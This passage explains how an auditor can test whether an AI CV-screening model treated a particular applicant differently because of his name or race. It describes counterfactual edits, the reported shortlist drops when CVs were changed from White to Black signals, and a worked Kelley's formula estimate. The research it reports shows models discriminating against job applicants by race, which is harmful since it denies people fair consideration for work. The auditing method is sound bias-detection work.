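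At a temperature of 0, repeating the request may give the same answer every time. In that case, the auditor can test how easily the decision changes by making harmless edits, such as changing line breaks or adding a few typing errors. If these edits reverse the decision as often as a new name does, the file was probably close to the cutoff and the name had no special effect.

The auditor should also swap other details that suggest a group. Mobley's CV lists Morehouse College, a historically Black college, which the plaintiffs argue could have indicated his race. An auditor could replace it with a college of similar standing. When Seshadri and colleagues changed both the name and the activities that suggested a person's background, more CVs fell off the shortlist than when they changed the name alone. The increase averaged 16 percentage points for changes from White to Black and 3 points for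 changes from Black to White.

Applicants can rarely run these tests themselves. The employer or vendor would have to keep the file, the prompt and a working copy of the model, and give an auditor access to them.

If the auditor can run the model only a few times, the system's average becomes useful again. Suppose a model scores CVs out of 100, and earlier tests found that changing the name has an average effect of zero, but that the effect varies between CVs with a standard deviation of 2 points. Repeated scores for the same CV have a standard deviation of 1.5 points. If one run under each name shows a gap of five points on the disputed CV, the reliability of that gap is 0.47, and Kelley's formula gives a best estimate of 2.4 points. If the average gap is still five points after 20 runs under each name, the reliability is 0.95 and the estimate is 4.7 points, so the results from other CVs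 hardly change the estimate.
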